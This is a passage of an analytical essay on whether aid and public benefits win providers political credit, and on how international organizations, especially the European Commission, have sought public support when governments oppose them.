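Medicine is a more personal benefit than a business grant. The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which the United States launched in 2003, pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood (2014) asked whether the program improved opinion of the United States in recipient countries, which numbered more than 80 (Dartmouth, 2014). They measured opinion with a Gallup question about whether people approved of US leaders' job performance.

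Comparing opinion in countries that received more and less aid would again mislead, because the United States might send more money to countries that already like it. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore used the severity of each country's HIV problem to predict how much aid it would get, then tested whether opinion of American leaders was better where predicted aid was higher. This method, known as instrumental variables, assumes that the severity of the epidemic affects opinion only through the aid. If that assumption holds, PEPFAR improved opinion substantially between 2007 and 2010.

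The assumption can be challenged because Barack Obama became president in the middle of the period. Obama, whose father was Kenyan, was especially popular in Africa, where HIV is also most common. PRI (2016) reports that the researchers controlled for the change of administration, but that control would not by itself remove a rise that was bigger in Africa than elsewhere.

Goldsmith and his co-authors credit the result to aid that was "targeted, sustained, effective, and visible". This explanation is sensible, but PEPFAR is a single programme with all four qualities, so it cannot show which of them mattered. In *Doing well by doing good* (2014), a Devpolicy summary of the work, they add that good opinion abroad can bring a country real foreign-policy benefits. But PEPFAR worked with the governments of the countries it served, so its patients did not have to choose between the programme and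 their own government.

Newspapers and ministers often identified COVID-19 vaccines by country, as Chinese, Russian or American. In *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023), Barham and colleagues surveyed people in six Latin American countries repeatedly during 2021. After people were vaccinated, their trust rose in the government of the country where they believed their vaccine had been developed. Telling people which countries had supplied the most doses also raised trust in the leading suppliers. People who trusted a supplier more also tended to believe it had acted for the common good. Latin American governments had bought many of these doses, so the suppliers gained goodwill even from vaccines they had sold.

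An international body might have gained less from providing the same vaccine. COVAX, the pool that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, distributed vials labelled with the manufacturer's name. If people credit the country they associate with a vaccine, they would have given Britain or the United States much of the credit for a COVAX dose.

### The mayor on the billboard

Politicians also compete for the credit. *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming* (Cruz and Schneider 2016) examines a $182 million programme in the Philippines, co-funded by the World Bank, that built village roads, water systems, clinics and schools. To try to keep politicians away from it, the programme's designers used a formula drawn up by university economists to pick out the poorest municipalities, sent the money straight into village bank accounts, and gave mayors no vote on which projects to build. A group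 of mayors petitioned to have the money sent through their own offices instead.

Taking part in the programme nevertheless helped mayors in the 2007 elections, raising the chance of re-election for a mayor or a mayor's relative from 59 to 71 percent. Cruz and Schneider count relatives because Philippine mayors face term limits and often pass the job to a spouse or child. The advantage appeared even where officials had announced a project but no money had arrived. Those mayors could not have stolen the money or used it to buy votes, and voters could not yet have been better off.

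The mayors had put up billboards with their own portrait in the middle and the donor's name in small letters in a corner. They cut ribbons and gave speeches. One politician got round a ban on naming roads after people in office by naming one after his late father, who shared his surname. Mayors visited villages in the programme 55 percent more often than other villages. Midwives, who had nothing to gain from being seen there, visited the two groups of villages at rates that did not differ significantly.

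Better information would have solved only part of the problem. In a household survey from two other provinces, Cruz and Schneider found 608 cases in which people correctly said that the mayor had not paid for a project. In 239 of these cases (39 percent), the respondent still credited the mayor with getting the project started. This is a reasonable guess in a system that depends on connections, where it is harder to believe that a formula assigns projects without regard to them.

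Local politicians can also gain votes from benefits that a national government provides. *Local Electoral Rewards from Centralized Social Programs* (2015) found that an antipoverty programme run by Mexico's national government added 2.8 percentage points to the vote for the local mayor's party. Gold and Lehr also found signs that parties in national government gained votes in regions that received EU money.

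None of these studies shows that the real provider lost the support the politician gained, and voters may well thank both. Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters tested this in *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (2018), using a US-funded health project in Bangladesh. Few people recognized the logo of USAID, the American aid agency. When the researchers told people who was paying, opinion of the United States improved slightly, and so did confidence in the local authorities. Views on American foreign policy did not change. A label that people read and believe can therefore win a foreign provider a little goodwill without reducing confidence in the local government, but that goodwill doesn't extend to the provider's wider policies.

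Aid seems to build trust more when foreigners deliver it in person. After the 2005 earthquake in northern Pakistan, foreign relief workers went to remote villages that had rarely seen outsiders, so villagers knew who had come without any publicity. Andrabi and Das surveyed the area four years later for *In Aid We Trust* (2017). Trust in foreigners was about 6 percentage points lower for every 10 kilometres from the fault line, matching the decline in foreign help, while trust in local people did not vary with distance.

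### When the benefit stops

Four years is a long time for gratitude to last after an emergency. The evidence on PEPFAR covers a longer period. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Building Prosperity, Stability, and Security Through Strategic Health Diplomacy*, a review of the programme's first 15 years, found that its effect on opinion of the United States lasted through 2016, the last year with data. But PEPFAR was still supplying drugs in 2016, so this may have been only specific support.

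When much poorer countries joined the EU in 2004, its average income fell. This pushed some western regions above 75 percent of the average, the cutoff for top-rate funding, without making them any richer, and they lost the top rate from 2007. Gold and Lehr compared them with western regions that kept it. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. By the 2009 election, the far-right vote had risen 1.0 to 1.2 points more in the regions that lost the top rate, and by 2014 the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Temporary payments softened the loss at first, which may be why the reaction built up slowly.

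Years of funding had evidently not made these regions loyal enough to keep supporting the EU as strongly after the money stopped. It is hard to tell whether their gratitude wore off or they resented the loss. Resentment could help the health agency if a government closed the agency's clinics and the patients knew which government had done it, but in the European case the EU itself had withdrawn the money.

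The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID in July. The cuts disrupted PEPFAR's work and so tested goodwill toward the United States more severely. General polls since then are a poor guide to how patients reacted, because tariffs and much else changed opinion of the United States in the same months, in countries with and without PEPFAR. A fair test would reverse the 2014 study and check whether approval fell most where HIV is most common. If it did, the approval gained through twenty years of treatment would have depended on the treatment continuing.

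### Which features make a benefit count?

These studies rarely separate one feature of a benefit from another, so ranking the features takes some judgement. The evidence is strongest for personal experience, which fits the findings on vaccinated Latin Americans, Pakistani villagers, European managers, and Welsh wards where people could see that jobs had come. Knowing about a benefit is a weaker substitute for experiencing it. In three EU-wide surveys with about 80,000 respondents, Lang and Lattmann found that managers and business owners were more likely than people outside the labour force to say they had personally gained from the regional funds, even after accounting for whether respondents had heard of the funds.

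The German experiment with the project sign suggests that visible benefits win little support from people who don't gain personally. Relying on visibility also favours cures over prevention, because people born since smallpox was eradicated don't notice its absence. Clear labels matter mostly because others will label the benefits if the organization doesn't. Steady delivery seems necessary, given what happened in the regions that lost their funding, but it is expensive and leaves the organization dependent on its funders.

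A new treatment, including one designed by an AI system, would be personal and easy to notice from the start, but the organization would have to choose whose name to put on it. Cruz and Schneider suggest that donors might do better to let local politicians earn some of the credit, because politicians who gain from a project have a reason to support it. Putting the minister's name over the clinic door may therefore be the health agency's best way to keep the clinic open. But when a later minister wants to close it, some patients will think, because of the name, that the clinic had always belonged to the ministry.

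## Can an international organization win over the public when governments disagree?

A minister who wants to shut the health agency's clinics will explain why on television, and voters who have never used a clinic may first hear of the agency from that minister. The agency can reply in public, as international organizations now do constantly, though for much of their history they had few ways to do so.

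### How international organizations began to address citizens

Officials of international organizations once dealt mainly with diplomats, who preferred discretion. Over the past 75 years, the organizations have built professional communication departments that plan campaigns and write messages for the public, according to research by the political scientist Matthias Ecker-Ehrhardt that Dellmuth and Tallberg summarize. Some organizations also run polls, such as the EU's Eurobarometer and the World Bank's Listening to the Citizens surveys. The European Commission has run publicity campaigns for decades. Political scientists use the term self-legitimation for an organization's efforts to persuade people that its authority is justified.

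Social media let officials reach people without going through a journalist. Ecker-Ehrhardt (2023), in *Public Legitimation by "Going Personal"*, examined what leading officials of the UN, the IMF, the WHO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) posted on Twitter. Such posts turn officials into the "personal face" of their organization and show enthusiasm, sympathy, anger or shame, which can be more convincing than a press release. But the organization then depends on those few people behaving well, and it becomes harder to claim that its authority rests on impersonal rules. Although the posts look conversational, officials mostly use them to broadcast, and a member of the public who replies with a complaint gains no say in the organization.

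### Whose praise and criticism people believe

Most people know little about international organizations, so they may rely on elite cues (public statements by politicians, groups or officials) as a shortcut to forming an opinion. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication by Global Elites*, tested how well such cues work on 9,673 people in Germany, the UK and the US.

YouGov ran the survey in January 2015. As in the 2019 experiment, respondents read one sentence about an organization and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. The sentence reported praise or criticism from most civil society organizations, from the respondent's own government or from the organization itself. For example, some people read that the UN "prides itself" on being highly democratic, and others that it "admits to" being highly undemocratic. Each respondent did this four times, once each for the UN, the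 EU (or, for Americans, the North American Free Trade Agreement, NAFTA), the IMF and the WTO.

Dellmuth and Tallberg, in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, an earlier article on the same experiment, give these average effects:

| Who was speaking | Effect of praise | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society organizations | +0.356 | −0.235 |
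| The respondent's own government | +0.283 | −0.243 |
| The organization itself | +0.084 (not significant) | −0.351 |

An organization's praise of itself had no detectable effect. It made no difference whether praise or criticism concerned democracy or problem-solving, which is consistent with the results of the 2019 experiment on procedure and performance.

Averaged over all three speakers, criticism lowered confidence by 0.277 points and praise raised it by 0.240. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that opponents of international organizations have an easier task than defenders, but their figures support this only weakly. The difference of 0.037 points is much smaller than the margin of error. It also comes from the organizations' criticism of themselves, which people probably believed because an organization has little to gain by admitting faults. An agency defending its clinics is unlikely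 to call itself highly undemocratic. When governments or civil society spoke, praise moved opinion slightly more than criticism did. Other studies do find that people react more strongly to criticism, so the general claim may still be right.

The effect of losing a government's backing is clearer. The table implies that confidence drops by about 0.53 points when a government switches from praise to criticism. In the 2019 experiment, learning that an organization was effective raised confidence by only 0.368 points.

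The effects varied between organizations. Praise from civil society raised confidence in the UN, the IMF and the WTO, but not detectably in the EU or NAFTA. Government praise raised confidence in the UN and the WTO, while government criticism lowered it in the WTO and the EU. Praise from the organizations themselves did not raise confidence in any of the five. As in the 2016 survey, opinions of the EU and NAFTA were hard to change, which Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute to years of argument about both. But fewer respondents rated those two organizations, and the differences in effect size were not statistically significant.

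In Germany, only criticism changed public opinion. In Britain, both praise and criticism did, except that criticism from civil society had no significant effect. In the United States, only the organizations' own confessions and praise from civil society changed opinion.

Government criticism lowered confidence only among people who identified with a governing party, and the effect grew with their trust in the government. A minister who attacked the clinics would mainly persuade the government's own supporters. Those are the voters it needs to persuade, because it risks losing them by closing the clinics. Opposition supporters may still like the agency, but most of them would have voted against the government anyway.

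Dellmuth and Tallberg think that an international organization's self-praise fails because people see the organization as biased. They also cite surveys from 2010 to 2014 in 52 countries, in which people had more confidence in environmental and women's groups than in governments, and slightly more in governments than in the UN. By 2017 to 2019, people had more confidence in the UN than in governments. Lack of trust is therefore a weaker explanation than it was, but even a trusted organization is not an impartial judge of itself. It can be more persuasive about other matters. Greenhill (2020), whom Dellmuth and Tallberg cite, found that UN endorsements of policies such as resettling Syrian refugees swayed people more than endorsements by prominent campaign groups.

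### Answering a government's criticism

People in the 2015 experiment read one message at a time, but real disputes have at least two sides. *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (Ghassim 2024) tested attacks and replies together. Its 2021 experiment asked more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia and Kenya, about the UN, the World Bank and the WHO. Some people learned of criticism by governments or protests by citizens, and some learned of an organization's reforms or its statements in its own defence.

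The statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, which agrees with the earlier result on self-praise, but they generally cancelled out the effect of the criticism and protests. The health agency therefore has good reason to answer the minister, though it can't expect the answer to make it more popular than it was before the attack.

The attacks in this experiment had only limited effects, so the reply had less damage to repair. The survey also guaranteed that people would see it. Outside a survey, a minister can usually get on the evening news, and Dellmuth and Tallberg point out that news media tend to cover international organizations negatively.

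An organization can also criticize the government instead of defending itself. UN criticism has reduced Americans' support for drone strikes, and international condemnation can weaken support at home for policies that break international law. But sanctions can make people rally around their leaders, and investigations by international courts can provoke public resistance, so a warning that patients will die if the clinics close is probably safer than a threat to punish the country.

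### Are citizens friendlier than their leaders?

Bypassing a government to appeal to its public makes most sense if the public likes the organization more than the people in charge do. Researchers tested this between 2017 and 2019 with two parallel surveys in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. One covered the general public, and the other covered 599 people in leading positions in government bureaucracies, political parties, business, civil society, the media and research. On a scale from 0 to 3, both groups rated their confidence in the UN, the WHO, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes.

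Average confidence was 1.8 among elites and 1.4 among citizens. Elites had more confidence in all six organizations, with the largest gap for the UN (0.6) and the smallest for the WTO (0.3). Brazil had the widest gap of the five countries, also 0.6.

So an organization that bypasses a country's leaders and appeals to its people will usually face a less friendly audience. Elites also had 0.4 points more confidence in their own national governments, which suggests that they trust institutions of all kinds more. The researchers chose the elite respondents by quota, not at random, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The elite average also includes journalists, professors and opposition politicians, so it is weak evidence about a particular minister who has chosen to oppose the organization.

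The gap between elites and citizens was widest for bureaucrats, which suggests that the agency's strongest supporters in a country may be the civil servants who work with it. The gap was narrowest for civil society leaders, so they were the least enthusiastic of the six elite groups, although praise from organizations like theirs had the largest effect in the 2015 experiment.

In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than elites, by 0.1 points, mainly because they rated the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO more highly. The Philippine government nevertheless took the country out of the ICC in March 2019, while the surveys were under way.

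The United States in 2025 is another possible exception. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Americans Really Think About the United Nations* (2025) lists President Donald Trump's withdrawals from the WHO, UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council and the Paris Agreement, and a proposal to cut UN funding by more than 80 percent. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on US Participation in the UN and ICC* concludes that the public did not support leaving such organizations. This conclusion is based on a June 2025 survey of 1,209 people, according to Voice of the People's *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies*. In that survey, 62 percent of respondents wanted the United States to join the ICC, as did 57 percent of Republicans.

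Respondents had first read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which few voters do. Gallup asked Americans a plainer question that September, and 63 percent rated the UN's performance as poor and 32 percent as good, according to Semafor's *Americans think UN is doing a poor job, poll shows* (2025). Many Americans apparently think that the UN does its job badly but still want their country to take part. Such support is more durable than satisfaction with results, but it did not prevent the withdrawals.

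### Trust at home and trust abroad

People who distrust their national institutions usually distrust international ones too. Researchers have found this for the EU, the IMF, the UN, the WTO and the ICC. People may be judging unfamiliar organizations by the national institutions they know, or some people may be more trusting than others. An international organization may therefore struggle to find allies among people who distrust their own government.

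People may also trust an international organization because a government they trust has influence in it. If so, when that government quarrels with the organization, its supporters would hear the criticism and also lose one of their reasons for trusting the organization.

Sánchez-Cuenca (2000) and De Vries (2018) proposed the opposite relationship, arguing that people compare what an international organization offers with what they have at home. On this view, someone who thinks national politicians are corrupt has less to lose by giving the EU more power than a citizen of a well-run country does. People who distrust domestic institutions do respond more strongly when an international organization endorses military action, which suggests that some of them look abroad for a second opinion.

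Both accounts can be true, because one can describe differences between people and the other differences between countries. Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet (2011) found both patterns in the EU. People who trusted their national parliament more also trusted the European Parliament more, but living in a country with trusted, well-run institutions reduced trust in the European Parliament. If this holds more widely, the agency has its best chance of winning more trust than the government in a badly governed country, although the people there who trust the government least will often be suspicious of the agency too.

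### Party loyalty in the United States

Koru and Mutz, who found that Americans rarely distinguish one international organization from another, also asked about fictitious ones. Republicans thought a fictitious organization was more liberal if it was described as international rather than national, whatever it did. Over the five waves of their survey, overall support for the four real organizations they tracked did not fall, but the parties moved further apart. An agency with an excellent record could therefore lose Republican support merely because it is international.

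This may be less true elsewhere. In *Ideology and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2024), Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that people in four countries associate particular organizations with particular political leanings. An agency that people can tell apart from others is more likely to get credit for its work, but it may also acquire a political label.

Party leaders have a lot of influence where party loyalty is strong. In another pair of experiments, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that statements by political parties tended to shape Americans' views of the UN and of NATO, the Western military alliance. *Political Elites and Attitudes Toward International Organizations in the Trump Era* (Xu, Küssau and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Trump effect" on opinion of international organizations, based on a 2020 national survey. Trump supporters in the survey were more likely to dislike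 these organizations, but some may have disliked them first and supported Trump because he agreed.

In survey experiments, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found that angry language about leaving the WTO lowered support for it among both ordinary Americans and policymakers. They attribute the effect to the tone, not just the arguments. An angry tone is harder for the agency to rebut than a false claim about its clinics. In other experiments, calling a withdrawal good for the national interest made Americans more likely to favour it.

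### The influence of other citizens

People also take cues from one another. *Peer Opinion and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2024) reports three experiments with about 9,600 people in Brazil, Germany and the United States in spring 2023. Participants saw invented information about other people's opinions of an organization, then rated their own confidence in it from 0 to 10.

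| Where participants saw others' views | Organization | When most approved | When most disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from earlier participants | WHO | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| A national opinion poll | IMF | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Ten replies to a social media post | UN | +0.4 | −0.8 |

All of these effects are larger than any in the 2015 experiment on elite cues. The comparison somewhat exaggerates their size, because the main results leave out the 16 to 19 percent of participants who could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Including those people made the effects smaller, and the effect of friendly replies about the UN was no longer significant.

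Some participants also read that their own government had praised or criticized the organization. This changed their confidence in the organization but did not consistently weaken the influence of other citizens. In the UN experiment, praise from the country's own UN ambassador made hostile replies more damaging to confidence.

These results suggest that the agency would gain more from publishing polls that show public trust in it than from praising itself. If 75 percent of people in the country trust the agency, a poll showing this may persuade some of the others, even while the minister is attacking it. An independent pollster should publish the figure, since people discount what an organization says in its own favour. But the tactic works only for an agency that is already popular, and an unfavourable poll would do at least comparable harm. Opponents can also fake a majority. The UN experiment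 needed only ten comments, and AI systems can now write thousands.

### When governments defend international organizations

In their statements about the IMF, governments defended it more often than they blamed it, according to Heinkelmann-Wild and co-authors (2025), whose study Dellmuth and Tallberg summarize. The study tested governments' reputation for blaming international organizations for unpopular decisions that the governments made themselves.

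Heinkelmann-Wild and co-authors explain this as a trade-off. Blaming the IMF may spare a government some anger at home, but it damages the government's credibility and puts the benefits of cooperation at risk. Governments are therefore more likely to defend the organization if they rely heavily on international cooperation, and to blame it if they expect politically damaging protest at home.

Government praise wins the health agency public support that self-praise cannot, which is encouraging for the agency as long as governments need it. But some of its popularity may therefore depend on ministers' praise. In a dispute with a government, the agency would lose that help in the country where it needed it most.

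Governments cannot reliably escape blame by blaming an international organization, though. *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) reports an experiment in Pakistan in June 2023 that tested whom people held responsible for unpopular economic policies in IMF programmes. Responsibility did not shift to the IMF when the government blamed it, or when the government stayed silent and let others blame it. In a separate experiment, attacks on the IMF made people blame it more, but they blamed their own government no less. The comparison with the clinics is loose, because IMF programmes impose hardship while the clinics provide treatment. Still, a minister who closes the clinics could damage the agency's reputation and take the blame anyway.

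## What happened when the European Commission sought support from citizens directly?

Survey experiments record how people react to a sentence about an organization, but the European Commission has been trying to win over real electorates since the 1960s. It has better means of doing so than most international bodies. It has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws, and it often has an ally in the European Parliament, which EU citizens have elected directly since 1979. But governments nominate the commissioners, and every government must agree to any treaty change that widens the Commission's powers. The Commission or the Parliament has several times used public backing, or the hope of it, to try to get something governments did not want to give.

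### Hallstein's plan of 1965

Walter Hallstein, a German law professor, was the first president of the Commission of the European Economic Community (EEC), the six-country forerunner of the EU. By the end of June 1965, the six governments had to agree how to pay for the common agricultural policy, which supported farm prices and mattered most to France. Warlouzet's archival study *Relancer la CEE avant la Chaise vide* ("Relaunching the EEC before the Empty Chair") describes a note of 2 March in which Hallstein's chief of staff considered using France's need for a deal to extract concessions on the EEC's institutions. President Charles de Gaulle faced an election in December, and Hallstein expected him to compromise to avoid angering French farmers.

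Under Hallstein's plan, customs duties and farm levies collected at the EEC's outer border would go to the EEC, giving it an income that national finance ministries could not withhold. This income would soon exceed the cost of the farm policy, and the Commission could spend the rest on other policies. The European Parliament would gain the right to amend the budget, and its version would pass by a simple majority if the Commission and two of the six governments accepted it, even if the other four opposed it.

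Hallstein presented the plan to the Parliament on 24 March, a week before the governments received it. Warlouzet sees this as an appeal to the representatives of a European people. Paul Collowald, then the Commission's deputy spokesman, recalls in CVCE's *Interview with Paul Collowald* (2002) that members of the Parliament had complained about learning of Commission decisions from the newspapers, so Hallstein may also have been responding to that complaint. Presenting it there first outraged the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville. The Parliament was also a weak stand-in for the public, because its members in 1965 were national politicians sent by their own parliaments.

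Robert Marjolin, a French vice-president of the Commission, had warned Hallstein against asking for more power for the Parliament. Marjolin preferred to bring national officials together regularly until they came to think in European terms, much as Haas's theory predicted they would. Both French commissioners voted against the plan. Hallstein thought the opportunity might never return, and as late as 29 June he still held that the time for a deal had not come.

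The talks broke down at midnight on 30 June. The next day France recalled its permanent representative and said it would not sit in the Council of Ministers, where governments vote, until it got its way. According to CVCE's *The 'empty chair' policy* (1997), this was the first time a member state had stopped the EEC from operating. Hallstein's plan was already failing, because almost all the governments, including West Germany's, which he had counted on, had rejected its institutional parts. De Gaulle's larger aim in the boycott was to keep France's veto, since the treaty would allow majority votes on farm policy and trade from January 1966.

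### The farmers' vote

The Spectator (1965) thought in July that de Gaulle had picked a good issue to fight over. It expected that he could tell farmers he had tried everything to make Europe keep its promises, and that the election would become a choice between France and Brussels. Many farmers disagreed, because their livelihoods depended on the farm policy and the boycott had left it without a financial settlement. In October the main farmers' union urged its members not to vote for de Gaulle. On 5 December he won about 45 percent of the vote and faced a second round, which few people had expected. Jean Lecanuet, a pro-European centrist, took nearly 16 percent.

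De Gaulle beat François Mitterrand two weeks later, but his party had reason to worry about the parliamentary elections due by 1967. Time reported that Lecanuet was building a new party to draw moderates and pro-Europeans away from the Gaullists. France resumed negotiations in January 1966 on condition that the farm-financing talks moved quickly.

All four steps that turn a benefit into political pressure worked here. Farmers knew what they gained, knew it came from a common European policy, had a union that could organize them, and had an election within months. The health agency's patients would need something like that union, but sick people are harder to organize than farmers.

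Historians disagree about how much the farmers mattered. In *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, Moravcsik writes that most scholars now trace de Gaulle's European policy mainly to economic interests, especially those of farmers. Critics accuse Moravcsik of misrepresenting the evidence and setting aside de Gaulle's wider foreign policy. Another explanation for the settlement is that the other five governments stayed united. De Gaulle had also been careful from the start. During the boycott, French officials kept attending committees on existing policies, and France cut its tariffs on schedule. The election probably hurried him toward a compromise he already needed.

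The farmers were defending a policy that paid them, and they did not ask for Hallstein's budget plan. The settlement, known as the Luxembourg compromise, gave the Commission none of the powers it had sought. Under it, ministers would try to find a solution everyone could accept when a country's very important interests were at stake. France added that the discussion must continue until all agreed, and the other five recorded that they did not share this view. The treaty stayed the same, but as Collowald tells it, governments got into the habit of blocking whatever did not suit them, which went further than de Gaulle had intended. Several governments liked having a veto, and West Germany had insisted on one over cereal prices in 1964.

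Hallstein left office in 1967. In 1970, the year after de Gaulle resigned, all six governments agreed to give the EEC its own revenue from farm levies and customs duties. They also gave the Parliament a limited say over the budget. The governments thus consented, on their own terms, to much of what Hallstein had tried to win by pressure five years earlier.

French farmers received European support for decades after that. In France's 2005 referendum on a constitution for the EU, 70 percent of them voted against it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Farmers’ EU knockout punch*. Farmers had their own complaints by then, including cuts to guaranteed prices. Still, their behaviour in 1965 and their vote in 2005 show that a group may fight for a benefit and later refuse to give its provider more power.

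### Debates and dialogues after 2005

France rejected the constitution on 29 May 2005 by 55 percent to 45, and the Netherlands rejected it three days later by about 62 to 38. In October the Commission responded with Plan D, for democracy, dialogue and debate. Margot Wallström, the commissioner responsible, wanted governments to hold national debates and the Commission to pay for discussions across borders. In a white paper on communication in February 2006, the Commission admitted that EU institutions in Brussels had mostly talked at people, and it promised to listen more and to work through national and local media.

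The Commission counted about 40,000 direct participants in the six main citizens' projects under Plan D, or roughly one EU resident in 12,000. Many more people visited the websites. The follow-up programme, Debate Europe, had a budget of about €7 million in 2008, less than two cents per resident. Spending and attendance this low could hardly change public opinion across the EU.

One of the better-designed projects brought about 360 randomly chosen people from all 27 member states to Brussels in October 2007. They received balanced briefing material, questioned experts and politicians, and answered the same survey before and after. They learned a good deal but became less keen on admitting new countries to the EU, a policy the Commission favoured. An organization that asks people to think carefully about its work cannot count on their agreement. Evaluators of the Plan D projects generally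 found that participants valued the experience, but could identify little effect on policy.

The Commission's debates played little part in what followed the two referendums. The governments put most of the constitution's contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. Only Ireland held a referendum on it. The Irish voted no in 2008 and yes in 2009, after receiving guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion.

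In 2012 the Commission began holding citizens' dialogues, usually public meetings at which a commissioner takes questions from the audience. It held about 1,600 of them between 2015 and spring 2019, with around 200,000 participants, or at most about one EU resident in 2,500. People who attend such meetings also tend to be interested in the EU already, so the dialogues missed most of the people the Commission most needed to reach.

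Such meetings mainly add to throughput legitimacy, because the people who attend can question officials but cannot decide anything. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of real participation, while bad procedure can undermine everything else. Her main example is the Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abuses in awarding contracts. The scandal overshadowed its work on enlarging the EU and helped opponents who called the EU undemocratic. A popular AI body or health agency would face the same imbalance, since one corrupt contract could lose it more support than hundreds of public meetings had won.

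People say they want to take part. In a 2026 survey reported by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 46 percent named more direct forms of participation as an effective way, beyond voting, to influence EU decisions. Fewer (42 percent) named parties, movements and unions. However, the question did not measure whether people would actually participate.

### A million signatures

The Lisbon Treaty created a stronger instrument, the European Citizens' Initiative, which opened in April 2012. If a million people from at least seven member states sign a request within a year, the Commission must answer it publicly. The Commission does not have to propose a law, and any law it proposes must still pass the Council and the Parliament. The first rules were so cumbersome that the EU rewrote them in 2019.

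By the end of 2023, ten initiatives had collected enough signatures and received a formal reply. The first, Right2Water, collected about 1.7 million valid signatures. It asked the EU to guarantee water and sanitation and to exempt water services from the rules that open up markets. The Commission took water out of a proposed law on public concessions in 2013, and a new drinking-water law in 2020 required member states to improve access for people without it. These changes were a real achievement, although the campaign did not get the enforceable right to water it wanted. Public-sector unions led the campaign, and most of the signatures came from Germany, where the concessions law had become a national controversy.

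The next initiative, One of Us, asked the EU to stop funding work that destroys human embryos. It had slightly more signatures, but the Commission refused to propose a law, and the EU courts upheld its right to refuse. In 2021 the Commission accepted a request from 1.4 million people to phase out cages for farm animals and promised a proposal by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline after farm groups objected to the cost. In all three cases the Commission decided how far to go. Organized citizens can use the procedure to gain some influence over the Commission's agenda, but it doesn't give the Commission any new power over a government that objects.

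### Choosing the Commission's president

The Lisbon Treaty also changed how the EU chooses the Commission president. Governments propose a candidate after "taking into account" the European elections, and the Parliament must then approve the person by a majority of its members. Before the 2014 election, the larger European parties took advantage of this by each naming a lead candidate, or *Spitzenkandidat*, and arguing that the winner should become president. A president chosen this way could claim a mandate from millions of voters, independent of national governments.

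| Election | Turnout | Lead candidate of the largest party | Who became president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 42.6% | Jean-Claude Juncker | Jean-Claude Juncker |
| 2019 | 50.7% | Manfred Weber | Ursula von der Leyen |
| 2024 | 50.7% | Ursula von der Leyen | Ursula von der Leyen |

The idea worked in 2014, although several heads of government disliked it. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, avoided endorsing Juncker after the European election. German newspapers accused her of deceiving voters, and within days she backed him. The governments nominated Juncker by 26 votes to 2, with Britain and Hungary against. Of all the Commission's appeals to the public, this came closest to overriding governments, and pressure from the German press clearly played a part.

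Juncker's popular mandate was weak, however. The Parliament had spent €16 million on a campaign promising voters that this election would be different, yet turnout was slightly lower than in 2009. In the Parliament's survey after the election, only 5 percent of voters said that influencing the choice of Commission president was a reason they voted. Most voters had chosen among national parties on national issues, and Juncker's party did not stand in Britain. The Parliament's leverage came from its right to reject any other candidate, which governments had granted it in a treaty.

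The Parliament could use that power only if it united behind one person, and in 2019 it could not. Weber had no majority there, and several governments opposed both him and the socialist candidate, Frans Timmermans. After long talks the governments nominated von der Leyen, the German defence minister, who had not been a candidate. The Parliament complained, then approved her with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. The governments had given way after the previous election, but this time they took back the choice even though turnout had risen by eight percentage points, to its highest level in 25 years.

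Von der Leyen stood as a lead candidate in 2024 and won a second term, but most governments wanted her anyway. Her case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if voters and governments preferred different people.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe

Von der Leyen had promised the Parliament in 2019 that citizens would have a say in reforming the EU. The Conference on the Future of Europe, jointly led by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, opened on 9 May 2021. Its organizers picked 800 people at random from across the EU, a third of them under 26, and divided them into four panels that each met for three weekends. Anyone could also post ideas on a website in 24 languages. The site had about five million visitors, and some 50,000 of them took an active part. Contributors who gave their details were more often male and better educated than the general population.

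Random selection made the panels far more representative than the audiences at citizens' dialogues. But the public had no say in choosing the panels, and most people never heard of the conference, so governments could ignore the panels without losing votes. An assembly of 449 people, most of them members of the European and national parliaments or representatives of governments and organizations, then turned the panels' recommendations into 49 proposals with more than 300 specific measures.

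Most of the measures could go ahead under the existing treaties, but the most far-reaching required treaty change, above all the proposal to end national vetoes in nearly every area where they remained. On the day the conference closed in May 2022, thirteen governments published a statement against what they called premature attempts to change the treaties. Six others soon said they were open to change. In June 2022 the Parliament asked governments to call a convention to draft amendments. A simple majority of the 27 could have done so, but they did not. The Parliament, which is directly elected, was itself sharply divided, and passed its own detailed amendments in November 2023 by only 291 votes to 274.

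The Commission kept the citizens' panels, which it controlled. It has since held more of them, each with about 150 people, on subjects such as food waste and studying abroad, and it used the panel's advice on food waste when it proposed reduction targets in 2023. Citizens therefore gained a small role in preparing laws, but member states kept their vetoes.

### When the results were bad

Hallstein's plan, the lead candidates and the conference were all attempts to strengthen the EU's input legitimacy. The euro was justified by its output, on the claim that everyone would gain if an independent ECB kept prices stable. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, Scharpf (2012) argues that the bank carried out its task faithfully but that the theory behind the task was wrong.

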